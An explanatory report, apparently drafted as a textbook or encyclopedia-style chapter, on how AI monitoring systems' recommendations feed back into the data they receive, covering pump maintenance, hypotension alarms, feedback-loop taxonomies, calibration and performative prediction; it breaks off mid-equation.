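# Feedback loops from AI recommendations into the systems they monitor

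## How advice from a monitoring system returns to it as data

Many monitoring systems now use artificial intelligence to turn measurements or records into advice. Hospitals use them to watch patients' blood pressure, factories to watch machines for wear, and police forces to choose where to patrol. Traffic managers and electricity companies use them too. The advice may be a forecast, a risk score, an alarm or a proposed action, and it is meant to prompt action. When somebody acts on it, the patient or the machine changes, and the next measurements differ from what they would otherwise have been. *Recommendation feedback* is a change in later readings or outcomes that people cause by acting on a model's recommendations.

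In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on models that influence what they predict, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out that standard machine learning assumes a fixed source of data that the model's own predictions cannot alter. A monitoring system breaks that assumption when people follow its advice, because their actions change the data it collects.

### The chain

The loop starts with the *state*, the actual condition of the thing monitored, such as the wear of a bearing. A sensor or a clerk turns the state into a *reading*, which is the only input to the *model*. The model uses the reading to compute a *recommendation*, the output as a person receives it. That person makes a *decision*, usually by following a *policy*, a written or habitual rule for turning readings and recommendations into actions. The *action* leads to a new state, which produces a new reading. Later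 somebody records an *outcome*, such as whether the machine failed or the patient died. Every so often developers *retrain* the model, which means refitting it to the accumulated readings and outcomes, and the refitted model issues the next recommendations.

Descriptions of monitoring software often end when the software issues advice. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), the international standard for such software, divides processing into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and, last, "advisory generation". None of these covers what a plant does with the advisory. *The Digital Twin Landscape at the Crossroads of Predictive Maintenance* (2022), a review of maintenance methods, includes that step in a control loop, in which the plant generates data, transmits it, analyses it and acts on it.

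Engineers call a monitoring system a closed loop when its advice affects the data it later receives, and an open loop when it doesn't. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that an open loop's behaviour follows fairly directly from its parts, whereas a closed loop's behaviour can be hard to predict from them, so analysts often have to use simulation.

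### Once round with a pump

In a factory's centrifugal pump, the bearings that hold the shaft wear over time. This wear is the state being monitored, but nobody can see it while the pump runs, so the plant uses a vibration sensor on the outside of the housing. A worn bearing vibrates more and, as the wear continues, runs hotter. *Monitoring and Predictive Maintenance of Centrifugal Pumps Based on Smart Sensors* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a battery-powered sensor that measures both vibration and temperature and sends a set of data, the reading, every half hour. The reading is an imperfect guide to wear because a misaligned shaft or a loose foundation bolt also increases vibration.

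Suppose the bearing's vibration stays at 2 millimetres per second for a year, then climbs to 6 within three weeks. The model warns that the bearing will probably fail within a month. Maintenance staff usually have time to act on such a warning. According to *Predicting Survival Time of Ball Bearings in the Presence of Censoring* (2023), a bearing departs from its normal vibration pattern well before it fails, while it is still easy to replace.

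The warning then goes to a human analyst, who decides whether to act on it. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) worked with analysts in the Swedish process industry, and their paper, *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, puts the share of informative alarms in such systems below 20%. Analysts therefore dismiss many alarms. This one looks real, so the analyst writes a work order and an engineer fits a new bearing. The vibration drops back to 2, and after a month there is no failure to record.

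The vibration data alone would show a bearing that grew noisy and then improved, although bearings do not repair themselves. Miller and Dubrawski (2020), in *System-Level Predictive Maintenance*, distinguish sensor data, maintenance logs and fault records. Here, only the logs record the maintenance action, so a model that receives only the sensor data and fault records cannot determine why the vibration fell.

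*A Cotraining-Based Semisupervised Approach for Remaining-Useful-Life Prediction of Bearings* describes a similar case at a steel plant in Wuhan, where burnt-out bearings had repeatedly stopped a production line. Staff used vibration data to predict the bearings' remaining life and replaced them before they began to fail rapidly, and no accident occurred.

Real records are often messier. Herzog, Marwala and Heyns (2007), in *Machine and Component Residual Life Estimation through the Application of Neural Networks*, used data on eight identical pumps at a South African mine plant. Over 791 days, operators stopped pumps eight times because of condition-monitoring warnings, but 11 failures still occurred. Herzog and colleagues attributed these partly to long gaps between measurements and inconsistent use of the warnings. The data did not give the reason for any stop. The pumps ran for an average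 of 469 days before the first failure or preventive stop but only 134 days between the first and second, so a pump's condition after repair can be much worse than new.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

In the pump example, the effect of the advice first shows up in the data with the first reading after the restart. The vibration is low, so the model computes a low risk. The model has not been retrained since the warning, so only its input has changed.

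Surgery offers a better-measured case of this fast loop. Software called the Hypotension Prediction Index uses the pressure wave in a patient's artery to compute a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of low blood pressure in the next few minutes. In *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, a pilot trial, a score above 85 set off an alarm. The anaesthetist then followed a scheme that suggested fluid, a drug to tighten the blood vessels, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat, a combination of these, or observation alone. Any treatment affected the pressure wave that the software used to compute its next score.

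Another trial isolated the effect. Under its protocol, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, staff connected the device to patients in both groups but kept it fully covered in the control group. The software ran in both groups, so the groups differed in whether staff could see its output and follow the accompanying treatment guidance. Median time with low blood pressure was 8.0 minutes with the device visible and 32.7 minutes with it covered, according to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a review of the field. The readings changed when staff could see the output, but the accuracy of the software's hypotension prediction index is still disputed. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) describe a debate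 over the reliability of earlier validation studies and ask whether an alarm based on blood pressure alone would work as well.

The slow loop runs through the training data and takes months. In the system Chen and colleagues designed, a central server relearns the alarm thresholds from accumulated data and sends them back to the devices on the pumps. Löwenmark and colleagues go further and use analysts' notes and old work orders in place of labels, the correct answers a model learns from. In either design, an engineer who replaces a bearing in March can change the alarms the plant receives in September. Refitting a model on data from its own period of use, without allowing for the actions it prompted, is called *naive retraining*.

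A plant can cut the slow loop by never retraining. The fast one stays for as long as anybody heeds the warnings.

### Where a decision can re-enter

These effects can be sorted by speed, but Pagan and colleagues sort them by the point at which a decision feeds back into the system. They divide the path to a decision into stages. A person enters the system from a wider population. The person's real characteristics (the state, in this report's terms) show up imperfectly in measured features (the reading) and, later, in an outcome. A model fitted to past pairs of features and outcomes produces a prediction, and the decision is based on that prediction. A decision can feed back into any stage except the computation of the prediction, which leaves five loops. Pagan and colleagues write about decisions on people, with lending as a frequent example; the last column below applies their scheme to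 the pump.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending | The pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who or what turns up in later data | People from groups with many refusals stop applying | The plant scraps the pump type that sets off most alarms |
| Individual | The state itself | A loan alters the borrower's real ability to repay | A new bearing removes the wear |
| Feature | The reading, even if the state stays put | A repaid loan raises the credit score | Running the pump slower lowers the vibration but leaves the wear |
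| Model | Which cases reach the training data | The lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan | Analysts write notes only on machines that raised an alarm |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Switching the pump off in time keeps a worn bearing from seizing |

One decision can start several loops at once. Replacing a bearing, for example, changes the machine's state, which in turn changes both the next reading and the eventual outcome. Pagan and colleagues observe that an outcome loop takes effect within the same round of decisions, while a sampling loop appears only later.

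Retraining on new data creates a model loop only if the decision determines which cases enter the training set. If every case enters whatever the decision was, the system has memory but no model loop. An outcome loop closes only if somebody uses the altered outcome again, for instance in retraining.

Individual and feature loops are the hardest to tell apart in practice. Pagan and colleagues criticize many papers for assuming that people's real qualifications change when they mean only that the measured ones do. The same mistake in machine monitoring would be to treat a machine that has only become quieter as one that has been repaired. Pagan and colleagues also distinguish "adversarial" versions of the loops, in which people respond strategically to get a better decision, as when a loan applicant opens extra credit lines to look more reliable. This could happen with monitored patients, though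 not with machines. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms because a high-risk score brings extra care.

The list of five loops has modest empirical support. Pagan and colleagues checked it against 27 papers, mostly on algorithmic fairness, and found that it covered the cases in them. They say that some of the loops could be split further.

### How a model goes wrong when its data change

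*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data developers used to fit a model and the data the model now receives. Its effect depends on which of the model's strengths one considers, and two of them need to be distinguished.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of bearing failure over the coming year for 100 pumps. It gives 20 noisy pumps a risk of 50% and 80 quiet ones a risk of 5%. By the end of the year, 10 of the noisy pumps and 4 of the quiet ones have failed. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and here it is perfect because both groups failed at the predicted rate.

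*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above those without it. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a paper on cancer prediction, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Pairing each of the 14 failed pumps with each of the 86 survivors makes 1,204 pairs. The failed pump has the higher score in 760 pairs, the lower score in 40, and the same score in 404. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (760 + 202) / 1,204, or about 0.80. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

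If the plant then switches to a better lubricant that halves both failure rates, 5 noisy pumps and 2 quiet ones fail the next year. The AUC barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.78, because the noisy pumps are still more likely to fail. But the model is now poorly calibrated, since it predicts 14 failures and only 7 occur. Anyone who checked only the ranking would conclude that the model still worked, while the plant kept replacing bearings at half the risk level it believed. The same problem arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment.

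Fybish and Susnjak call a change like this one *concept shift*, because the same reading now goes with a different risk. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of readings changes but the risk that goes with each reading stays the same. If the plant aged and had 40 noisy pumps instead of 20, each still with an even chance of failing, the model's probabilities would remain correct. Either kind of shift is recommendation feedback only if it would not have happened without the model's advice. Here, that means asking whether the plant would have changed its lubricant without the model's warnings, which the failure counts can't show because they are the same in both cases.

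### Positive and negative feedback

In engineering, positive feedback amplifies a disturbance and negative feedback dampens it, and neither term implies praise or blame. The pump is an example of negative feedback because high vibration leads to a repair, which lowers the vibration. The operating theatre is another example because falling blood pressure leads to treatment that raises it. In both cases, the damping is the system's purpose.

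Outside engineering, people often use "negative feedback loop" to mean a harmful one. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses the phrase for a loop in which prison cuts people off from finance, which makes them more likely to reoffend. An engineer would call that loop positive because it reinforces itself.

Negative feedback can also make errors grow. Let *x* be the distance of a patient's blood pressure from its target, and suppose each round of treatment pushes back by a multiple *c* of that distance, so that the next distance is *x* − *cx*. With *c* at 0.5, a pressure 10 points too low is 5 too low after one round and 2.5 after two. With *c* at 2.5, the treatment still pushes against the error every time, but it overshoots, so 10 too low becomes 15 too high and then 22.5 too low. Positive feedback corresponds to a *c* below zero, and at −0.5 the error grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5 without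 changing direction. Real treatment is much less crude, but correction does have drawbacks. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, those whose anaesthetists followed the index had less low blood pressure than the control group but more high blood pressure.

For these reasons, Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a loop settles down, and whether it settles somewhere desirable. They simulated an online platform that recommends an item to 1,000 users and estimates each user's interest on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and a stable feature loop, which kept bringing in new clicks, reduced the error to about zero. In another run, the model began without bias, but recommending the item made a user more likely to click, and not recommending it made a click less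 likely. This outcome loop was also stable, but it drove the predictions about 0.2 away from users' real interest and held them there, too high for one group and too low for the other.

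## What separates this feedback from an ordinary physical change

Feedback from a recommendation differs from an ordinary physical change in its cause and, often, in how it affects the relation the model learned between readings and outcomes. The change itself is often physically the same. A new bearing runs quietly whether a warning or a maintenance schedule prompted the replacement, and a drug raises a patient's blood pressure by the same mechanism whether or not an alarm came first.

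### The counterfactual test

An *endogenous change* is one that would not have happened if the model had issued a different recommendation or none. An *exogenous change* would have happened whatever the model recommended. In principle, the test is whether the change would still have occurred if the ward or plant had started in the same state and only the recommendation had been altered or withheld. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital examples, the ageing of the population is exogenous, while a change in patient arrival patterns caused by a predictive triage system is endogenous.

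*Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) states the same test in terms of control theory. The environment's next state is a function of its current state, the learner's action and outside influences. The drift is endogenous if that function depends on the learner's action, and purely exogenous if it does not.

For a single case, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the quantity of interest as

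E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the expected outcome Y for a case with reading x when somebody sets the prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention: somebody fixes the prediction by hand, instead of looking up cases that happened to receive it. If the expected outcome varies with ŷ, the prediction influences the outcome. Looking up cases is not enough because, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, point out, predictions themselves depend on the readings. Patients with high risk scores would fare worse than patients with low ones even if nobody ever saw a score.

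The test also needs a stated baseline, since comparing with "a different recommendation" and with "no recommendation" can give different answers. Suppose doctors treat 20% of patients with a certain reading when they have no software, 90% when the software raises an alarm, and 5% when it shows an all-clear, which reassures them. The alarm increases treatment by 70 percentage points compared with no software and by 85 compared with the all-clear. A hospital can't always use its current practice as the baseline. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* that once a model is in use, "usual care" may already include its influence.

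*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses "endogenous drift" differently from this report. There it means that some variable inside the system has begun to respond differently to its causes, whatever the reason. A new treatment guideline that had nothing to do with the model would count as endogenous under that definition, but exogenous as the term is used here.

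### How the same reading comes to mean something else

The effect on the model follows from three premises.

1. Developers fitted the model to data from a time when people followed an old policy, so the relation it learned between readings and outcomes has that policy built in.
2. The model's recommendations change the policy.
3. The readings do not fully record the actions that people take.

The same reading can then lead to a different outcome than before, although the physiology or physics is unchanged.

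Take patients whose blood pressure readings look alike at a given moment. Without treatment, 40% of them go on to develop hypotension (low blood pressure); with treatment, 10% do. If doctors treat a share *t* of these patients, chosen at random, the overall rate is

40% × (1 − *t*) + 10% × *t*.

Under the old policy, doctors treat 20% of patients with this reading, so the rate is 32% + 2% = 34%, and a well-fitted model predicts a 34% risk for them. After the hospital installs the model, doctors respond to its alarms by treating 90% of these patients, and the rate falls to 4% + 9% = 13%. Neither the patients' physiology nor the drug's effectiveness has changed. The model's 34% is now wrong because it was an average over treated and untreated patients, and the proportion treated has changed.

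Barboza and colleagues prove a general version of this. When one variable in a causal chain starts responding differently to its causes, the probability of the outcome given all its direct causes stays the same, but the outcome's probability given something further upstream may change. Here the outcome's direct causes are the patient's condition and the treatment. The doctor's decision is the variable that responds differently, and the reading is upstream of it.

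Other events could produce the same fall in the rate:

| What happened | Share treated | Risk if untreated / treated | Rate for the same reading | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% / 10% | 34% | |
| Alarms lead doctors to treat more | 90% | 40% / 10% | 13% | Endogenous |
| An unrelated guideline leads doctors to treat more | 90% | 40% / 10% | 13% | Exogenous |
| Patients with this reading are less ill than before | 20% | 15% / 5% | 13% | Exogenous |

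Readings and outcomes alone can't distinguish the last three rows, but correcting the model can. Suppose developers refit it so that it gives this reading a risk of 13%, which is too low to set off an alarm. If an unrelated guideline caused the rate to fall, doctors go on treating 90% of the patients and the new figure is right. If the alarms caused it, treatment drops back towards 20% and the rate climbs back towards 34%. Refitting the model can therefore undo an endogenous change, but not an exogenous one.

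Both kinds of cause can also act at once. If the guideline alone would have raised treatment to 50%, the rate would have fallen to 25% without the model. Nine points of the fall are then exogenous, and the other 12, which come from the model, are endogenous. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) consider such mixtures the normal case because seasons, markets and policies keep changing while a model is in use. They represent the data as a weighted blend of both kinds of shift.

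### Whether the premises hold

The best-known evidence that models absorb the effects of an old policy comes from pneumonia care. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues built to identify pneumonia patients at high risk of death, so that hospitals could send the others home. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where more aggressive treatment improved their survival. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed care, asthmatics might have received less of it. The direction of this bias is predictable. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) reports that a model fitted in the standard way underestimates the untreated risk of the cases that used to respond well to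 treatment.

Schulam and Saria then isolated the effect in a simulation. They generated 24-hour records of a health marker for simulated patients under two treatment policies, keeping everything else the same, and trained the same kind of model on each set of records. When both versions were tested on a common set of patients 12 hours into their stay, their risk scores for the same patient, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.083 on average. The AUC was 0.853 for one version and 0.832 for the other. That difference in AUC is small, but a 0.083 shift in risk score could move many patients across a treatment threshold. Training only on untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because doctors don't choose at random which patients to leave untreated.

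This premise has an exception. The learned relation still fits if the training data come from a period when people were already following the model and the new version makes the same predictions as the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show this for a simple case in which the outcome shifts in proportion to the prediction. The extra error grows with the square of the prediction's influence on the outcome and with the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions, and it is zero only if either is zero.

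It is easier to assume that recommendations change the policy than to establish it. Yang and colleagues divide the path from model to patient into three steps: whether the recommendation entered the clinician's thinking, what the clinician decided, and what treatment the patient received. A recommendation can fail to have an effect at any of these steps. Doctors may agree with 90% of alarms because they would have treated those patients anyway, in which case the rate stays at 13%, where it was before the model arrived. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, since a patient may go without a recommended drug because the doctor rejected the recommendation or because the pharmacy ran out.

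For this question, a trial provides stronger evidence than a log. The surgical trial with the covered device is good evidence that seeing the output, together with the accompanying guidance, changed what anaesthetists did in that setting. It does not show that a different alarm on a busier ward would have the same effect.

A policy can also change while the share of patients treated stays the same. Suppose half the patients with our reading are frail and half are robust, and the sensor data don't show which are which. Without treatment, 60% of the frail and 20% of the robust develop hypotension; with treatment, 15% and 5% do. These average out to the 40% and 10% used above. If doctors treat a random 20% of these patients, 34% of the whole group develop hypotension, as before. If a recommendation persuades doctors to treat the same number of patients but choose only frail ones, 31% do. For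 this reason, Yang and colleagues warn that overall adherence rates do not define a policy.

The premise that records are incomplete depends more on the setting than the other premises do. An intensive care unit may record every change in a drip, while a factory's vibration data contain no record of a repair. Yang and colleagues observe that routine medical records often show the treatment a patient received but not the one the clinician intended, and may not show whether the clinician consulted the model. Even when a risk score is stored in a database, clinicians may not have seen it in time.

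The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the action works. If treated and untreated patients both had a 40% risk, changing the policy could not affect the rate.

### The reply from control engineering

Control engineers have long built devices that alter what they measure. A thermostat, for example, heats the room whose temperature it senses, and this effect is well understood. From the perspective of control theory or reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions by their results), the trouble with feedback from AI recommendations comes from modelling the wrong thing.

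The reply is that a model should predict the next state from both the present state and the action. In the hypotension example, it should learn that 40% of patients develop hypotension without treatment and 10% with it. Those rates were the same before and after the alarms, whereas the 34% depended on what doctors did as well as on the patients. Anyone who knows the two underlying rates can calculate the result of any policy, including one nobody has tried. For example, if doctors treat half the patients at random, 25% will develop hypotension. On this view, a hospital only needs to log its actions and include them in the model. The feedback remains, but it is no longer puzzling, because the relation the model learned is still true.

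Theory supports this reply, which is the fixed half of Barboza and colleagues' result with treatment counted among the direct causes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), whose *Performative Prediction* founded the formal study of predictions that influence their targets, accept that any such problem can be recast as reinforcement learning. They caution that such a broad framework loses the structure that makes the problem tractable.

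Schulam and Saria's simulation also supports this. They trained a second model to estimate what would happen to each patient without treatment. When the treatment policy in the training data changed, this model's risk scores moved by 0.001 instead of 0.083, and its AUC stayed at 0.872. Such a model is also more useful to a doctor deciding whether to treat, who wants to know the risk without treatment. That risk is 40%, and the doctor would be badly misled by a figure of 13% that holds only because colleagues keep treating.

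The reply succeeds in principle. With a complete record of states and actions, neither the first premise nor the third would pose a problem, because the learned relation would no longer depend on the old policy. The objections to the reply concern what people can record and what they are willing to try.

### Where the reply fails in practice

**Actions go unrecorded.** Partial logging helps less than one might expect. Suppose staff chart only half of all treatments, so that many treated patients look untreated. Under the old policy, 90 of every 100 patients have no charted treatment, and 33 of those 90 (37%) develop hypotension. Under the new policy, 55 have no charted treatment, although 45 of them were treated, and 15% of the 55 develop hypotension. A model that includes the charted treatments would still estimate that the risk of doing nothing had more than halved.

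Data can record every action and still omit the reasons for it. In the earlier example of frail and robust patients, suppose doctors treat 40% of the frail, whom they recognise at a glance, and none of the robust. If the chart records every treatment but not frailty, it shows hypotension in 15% of treated patients and 35% of untreated ones, a benefit of 20 points when the true average is 30. Schulam and Saria tested this kind of failure with a third treatment policy that broke their method's assumptions. Under this policy, their action-aware model's scores moved by 0.128 and its AUC fell to 0.829. Its AUC was still higher than the ordinary model's 0.806, but its ranking of patients changed more than the ordinary model's did. Schulam and Saria stress that no statistical test on the data can confirm the assumptions, so someone who knows the ward has to judge whether they are plausible.

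A model can't learn what happens to untreated patients if doctors always treat. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* therefore requires that every case have some chance of receiving the baseline action, which here is no treatment. That chance shrinks as doctors follow a good alarm more often. If 100 patients a month have the risky reading, 80 of them went untreated under the old policy and 10 do under the new one. At full compliance none would, and the hospital could no longer detect whether the risk without treatment had fallen from 40% to 30%. Reinforcement learning ordinarily gets around this by experimenting, but a hospital cannot withhold treatment at will to keep its data balanced.

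**People respond to the forecast itself.** *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, describes a service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it and increases traffic. The action here consists of thousands of private decisions that nobody logs, whereas in a hospital one can at least point to the action.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that a service generally cannot isolate the effect of its forecasts just by counting them as actions, logging them and including them as inputs. Most models always give the same forecast for the same reading. The data then contain no case with that reading and a different forecast, so no analysis can separate the influence of the forecast from that of the conditions that produced it. The same problem arises with the treatment that doctors never omit.

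The paper also describes three ways to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the readings behind it, all of which require a record of the predictions. The first is to have a little randomness in the predictions. The second works under further assumptions when predictions come in steps. For example, if an alarm sounds at scores above 85, patients at 84 and 86 are nearly alike, but only the second sets it off. The third may work when the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between readings and outcomes.

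None of this justifies ignoring actions. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) says its most stringent assumption is probably that no hidden factors influenced past decisions, but it finds that predictions made without regard to treatment have "equally serious" limitations. A model built with an imperfect log of actions depends less on the old policy than one built without a log, but the next change of policy may still affect it.

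### Natural events, social events and two "levels"

An older distinction is based on what is being predicted. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he reasoned that an authoritative forecast would itself cause economic activity and so change the result. He thought forecasts of social events had this defect but forecasts of natural events did not.

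In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true despite its influence, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In the hypotension example, suppose the share of patients treated rises steadily from none at a forecast of 0% to all at a forecast of 40%. A forecast of 34% then prompts so much treatment that only 14.5% develop hypotension. A forecast of about 23% comes true, because doctors treat 57% of patients and about 23% develop hypotension. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts which match their own consequences can always be found efficiently. It also shows that these forecasts can be useless, because a forecast may match the average outcome while explaining none of the variation between cases.

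Morgenstern's contrast has held up better than his conclusion, but it draws the line in the wrong place for monitoring systems. Blood pressure and bearing wear are natural quantities, and forecasts alter both. The sociologist Robert Merton drew the line more carefully. In a passage quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, he observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, and said the effect is absent from nature "untouched by human hands". That description does not fit a patient in intensive care, whom many people treat. The philosopher Karl Popper, quoted in University Discoveries' *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, at first believed that only the social sciences had to deal with predictions influencing events, but later found the same influence in biology.

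Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, take a newer version of this distinction from *Sapiens*, a popular history by Yuval Noah Harari. Predictions do not affect outcomes in a *level-one* system, such as the weather, but they do in a *level-two* system, such as the oil market. If a model forecasts a $20 rise in the oil price, news of the forecast could set off buying that pushes the price even higher. Balcarcel and colleagues place intensive care models mostly at level two because doctors use them to change what happens.

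The terms give clinicians a quick warning, but their meaning has changed since Harari used them. He was writing about chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, as BusinessLIVE's *Rand's role as a risk barometer* (2018) explains. The hypotension example involves an effective drug and no chaos. A more serious weakness is that the terms label whole systems. Covering the screen of a hypotension monitor would turn the operating theatre into a level-one system, and uncovering it would make it level two again, even with the same patient and the same drugs. Balcarcel and colleagues come close to this point when they separate models that only estimate risk from models that inform treatment. The counterfactual test avoids the problem because it applies to a particular change and a particular recommendation.

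### Four cases that strain the definitions

Tomorrow's rain gauge reading is the clearest exogenous case, because a forecast does not change how much rain falls that day. If the recorded outcome is instead the number of people who get wet, the forecast changes it, because some of them take umbrellas. The time period also matters, because climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather patterns, as Perdomo points out. Fybish and Susnjak accordingly describe feedback as less prevalent in weather prediction, not as absent from it.

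An alarm's effect on a treated patient can be uncertain even when it looks clear. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, software predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop hypotension within six hours, doctors give fluid and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The chart doesn't show whether the alarm caused this, because that depends on what the doctors would have done without it. If a nurse was already on the way with the same drugs, the stable pressure is exogenous, even though it followed an alarm. If the doctors would have noticed the problem an hour later, the alarm changed one hour of the record and prevented any harm the delay would have caused.

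A reading can change when the state does not, as when a patrol log grows while the amount of crime stays the same. Software sends officers to a district, where they record offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The log would not have grown if the software had sent them elsewhere, so the change is endogenous. In the hypotension example, people's actions altered the outcome that followed a reading, whereas here they alter how much of the state gets recorded. Both can happen together, since patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note.

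A forecast that nobody reads should change nothing. Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts private and held that they have no causal power, which is why covering the device made a good control condition in the surgical trial. But Yang and colleagues mention that introducing a model may alter ordering systems, how closely patients are monitored or clinicians' behaviour, even where nobody uses a particular recommendation. Suppose nurses on a ward with the new device check blood pressure more often, whatever it displays. By the definitions above, that change is exogenous because no difference in the recommendations would have prevented it, yet it would not have happened without the device. A trial that compares visible screens with covered ones excludes this change from the measured effect, while a comparison between wards with and without the device includes it.

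## Performative prediction, the formal theory

*Performative prediction* is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. The theory of learning from data in that situation has the same name, and it grew out of a 1954 result about a single published forecast.

### A forecast that comes true after publication

In the hypotension example where doctors treat steadily more patients as the forecast rises, let *R*(*p*) be the rate of hypotension that follows when the hospital publishes the forecast *p*. *R*(*p*) = 40% − 0.75*p* for forecasts up to 40%, at which doctors treat everyone, and stays at 10% for higher forecasts. A forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which in this example happens at about 23%.

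Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Simon, who studied elections, proved that such a forecast exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof for a single number as a picture, which amounts to this:

1. Forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1. Let *g*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − *p* be the gap between them.
2. At *p* = 0 the gap is zero or positive, because *R*(0) cannot be below 0.
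3. At *p* = 1 the gap is zero or negative, because *R*(1) cannot be above 1.
4. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere on the way. At that point *R*(*p*) = *p*.

Step 4 is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same work for forecasts made up of several numbers.

Alarms can break the continuity condition. Suppose doctors treat only patients whose forecast is 30% or more, so that any forecast under 30% leads to a rate of 40% and any other forecast leads to 10%. No single forecast then comes true. The theorem also gives no method for finding a forecast that comes true. It covers only one published figure, whereas a monitoring model gives a separate forecast for every reading.

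### From one number to a model

Perdomo and colleagues carried the idea over to machine learning. In their notation, θ is the list of numbers that fixes a model, its parameters. A case *z* consists of a reading *x* and an outcome *y*. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures the error of model θ on that case, for instance the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Four definitions build on these:

- The *distribution map* D assigns to each model θ the distribution of cases, D(θ), that arises once people use that model.
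- The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this one produces.

Stability and optimality differ in which data they use to compare models. Stability compares models on the same data, D(θ), so developers can test for it by refitting the model to the records they have and checking whether the refit does any better. Optimality compares each model on the data that would result from using it. Developers generally cannot test for this with existing records, because data collected under one model do not show how another would do once people acted on its predictions.

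A further quantity, the *sensitivity* ε, measures the strength of the feedback. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. On the right is the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance: if each distribution were a heap of earth, it would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting amount times distance. At ε = 0 the model has no influence on the data, and stable, optimal and ordinary best-fitting models coincide.

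### A coin that leans towards its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a visible sign *X*, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, while the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The coin therefore has its own bias μ, plus a further bias in the direction the model forecasts.

When μ and ε are both 0.2, the best fit before anyone uses a model is θ = 0.20. Deploying that model changes the coin, so the next fit is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24, and the one after is 0.248. The fits converge to the stable model, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

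| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when *X* = +1 | True chance once deployed | Deployed loss (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static fit | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost 7 points but has a lower loss, because its more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

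### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two routes to a low loss. Suppose model φ is in use and developers consider replacing it with θ. Writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data D, they split the performative risk of the new model into

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

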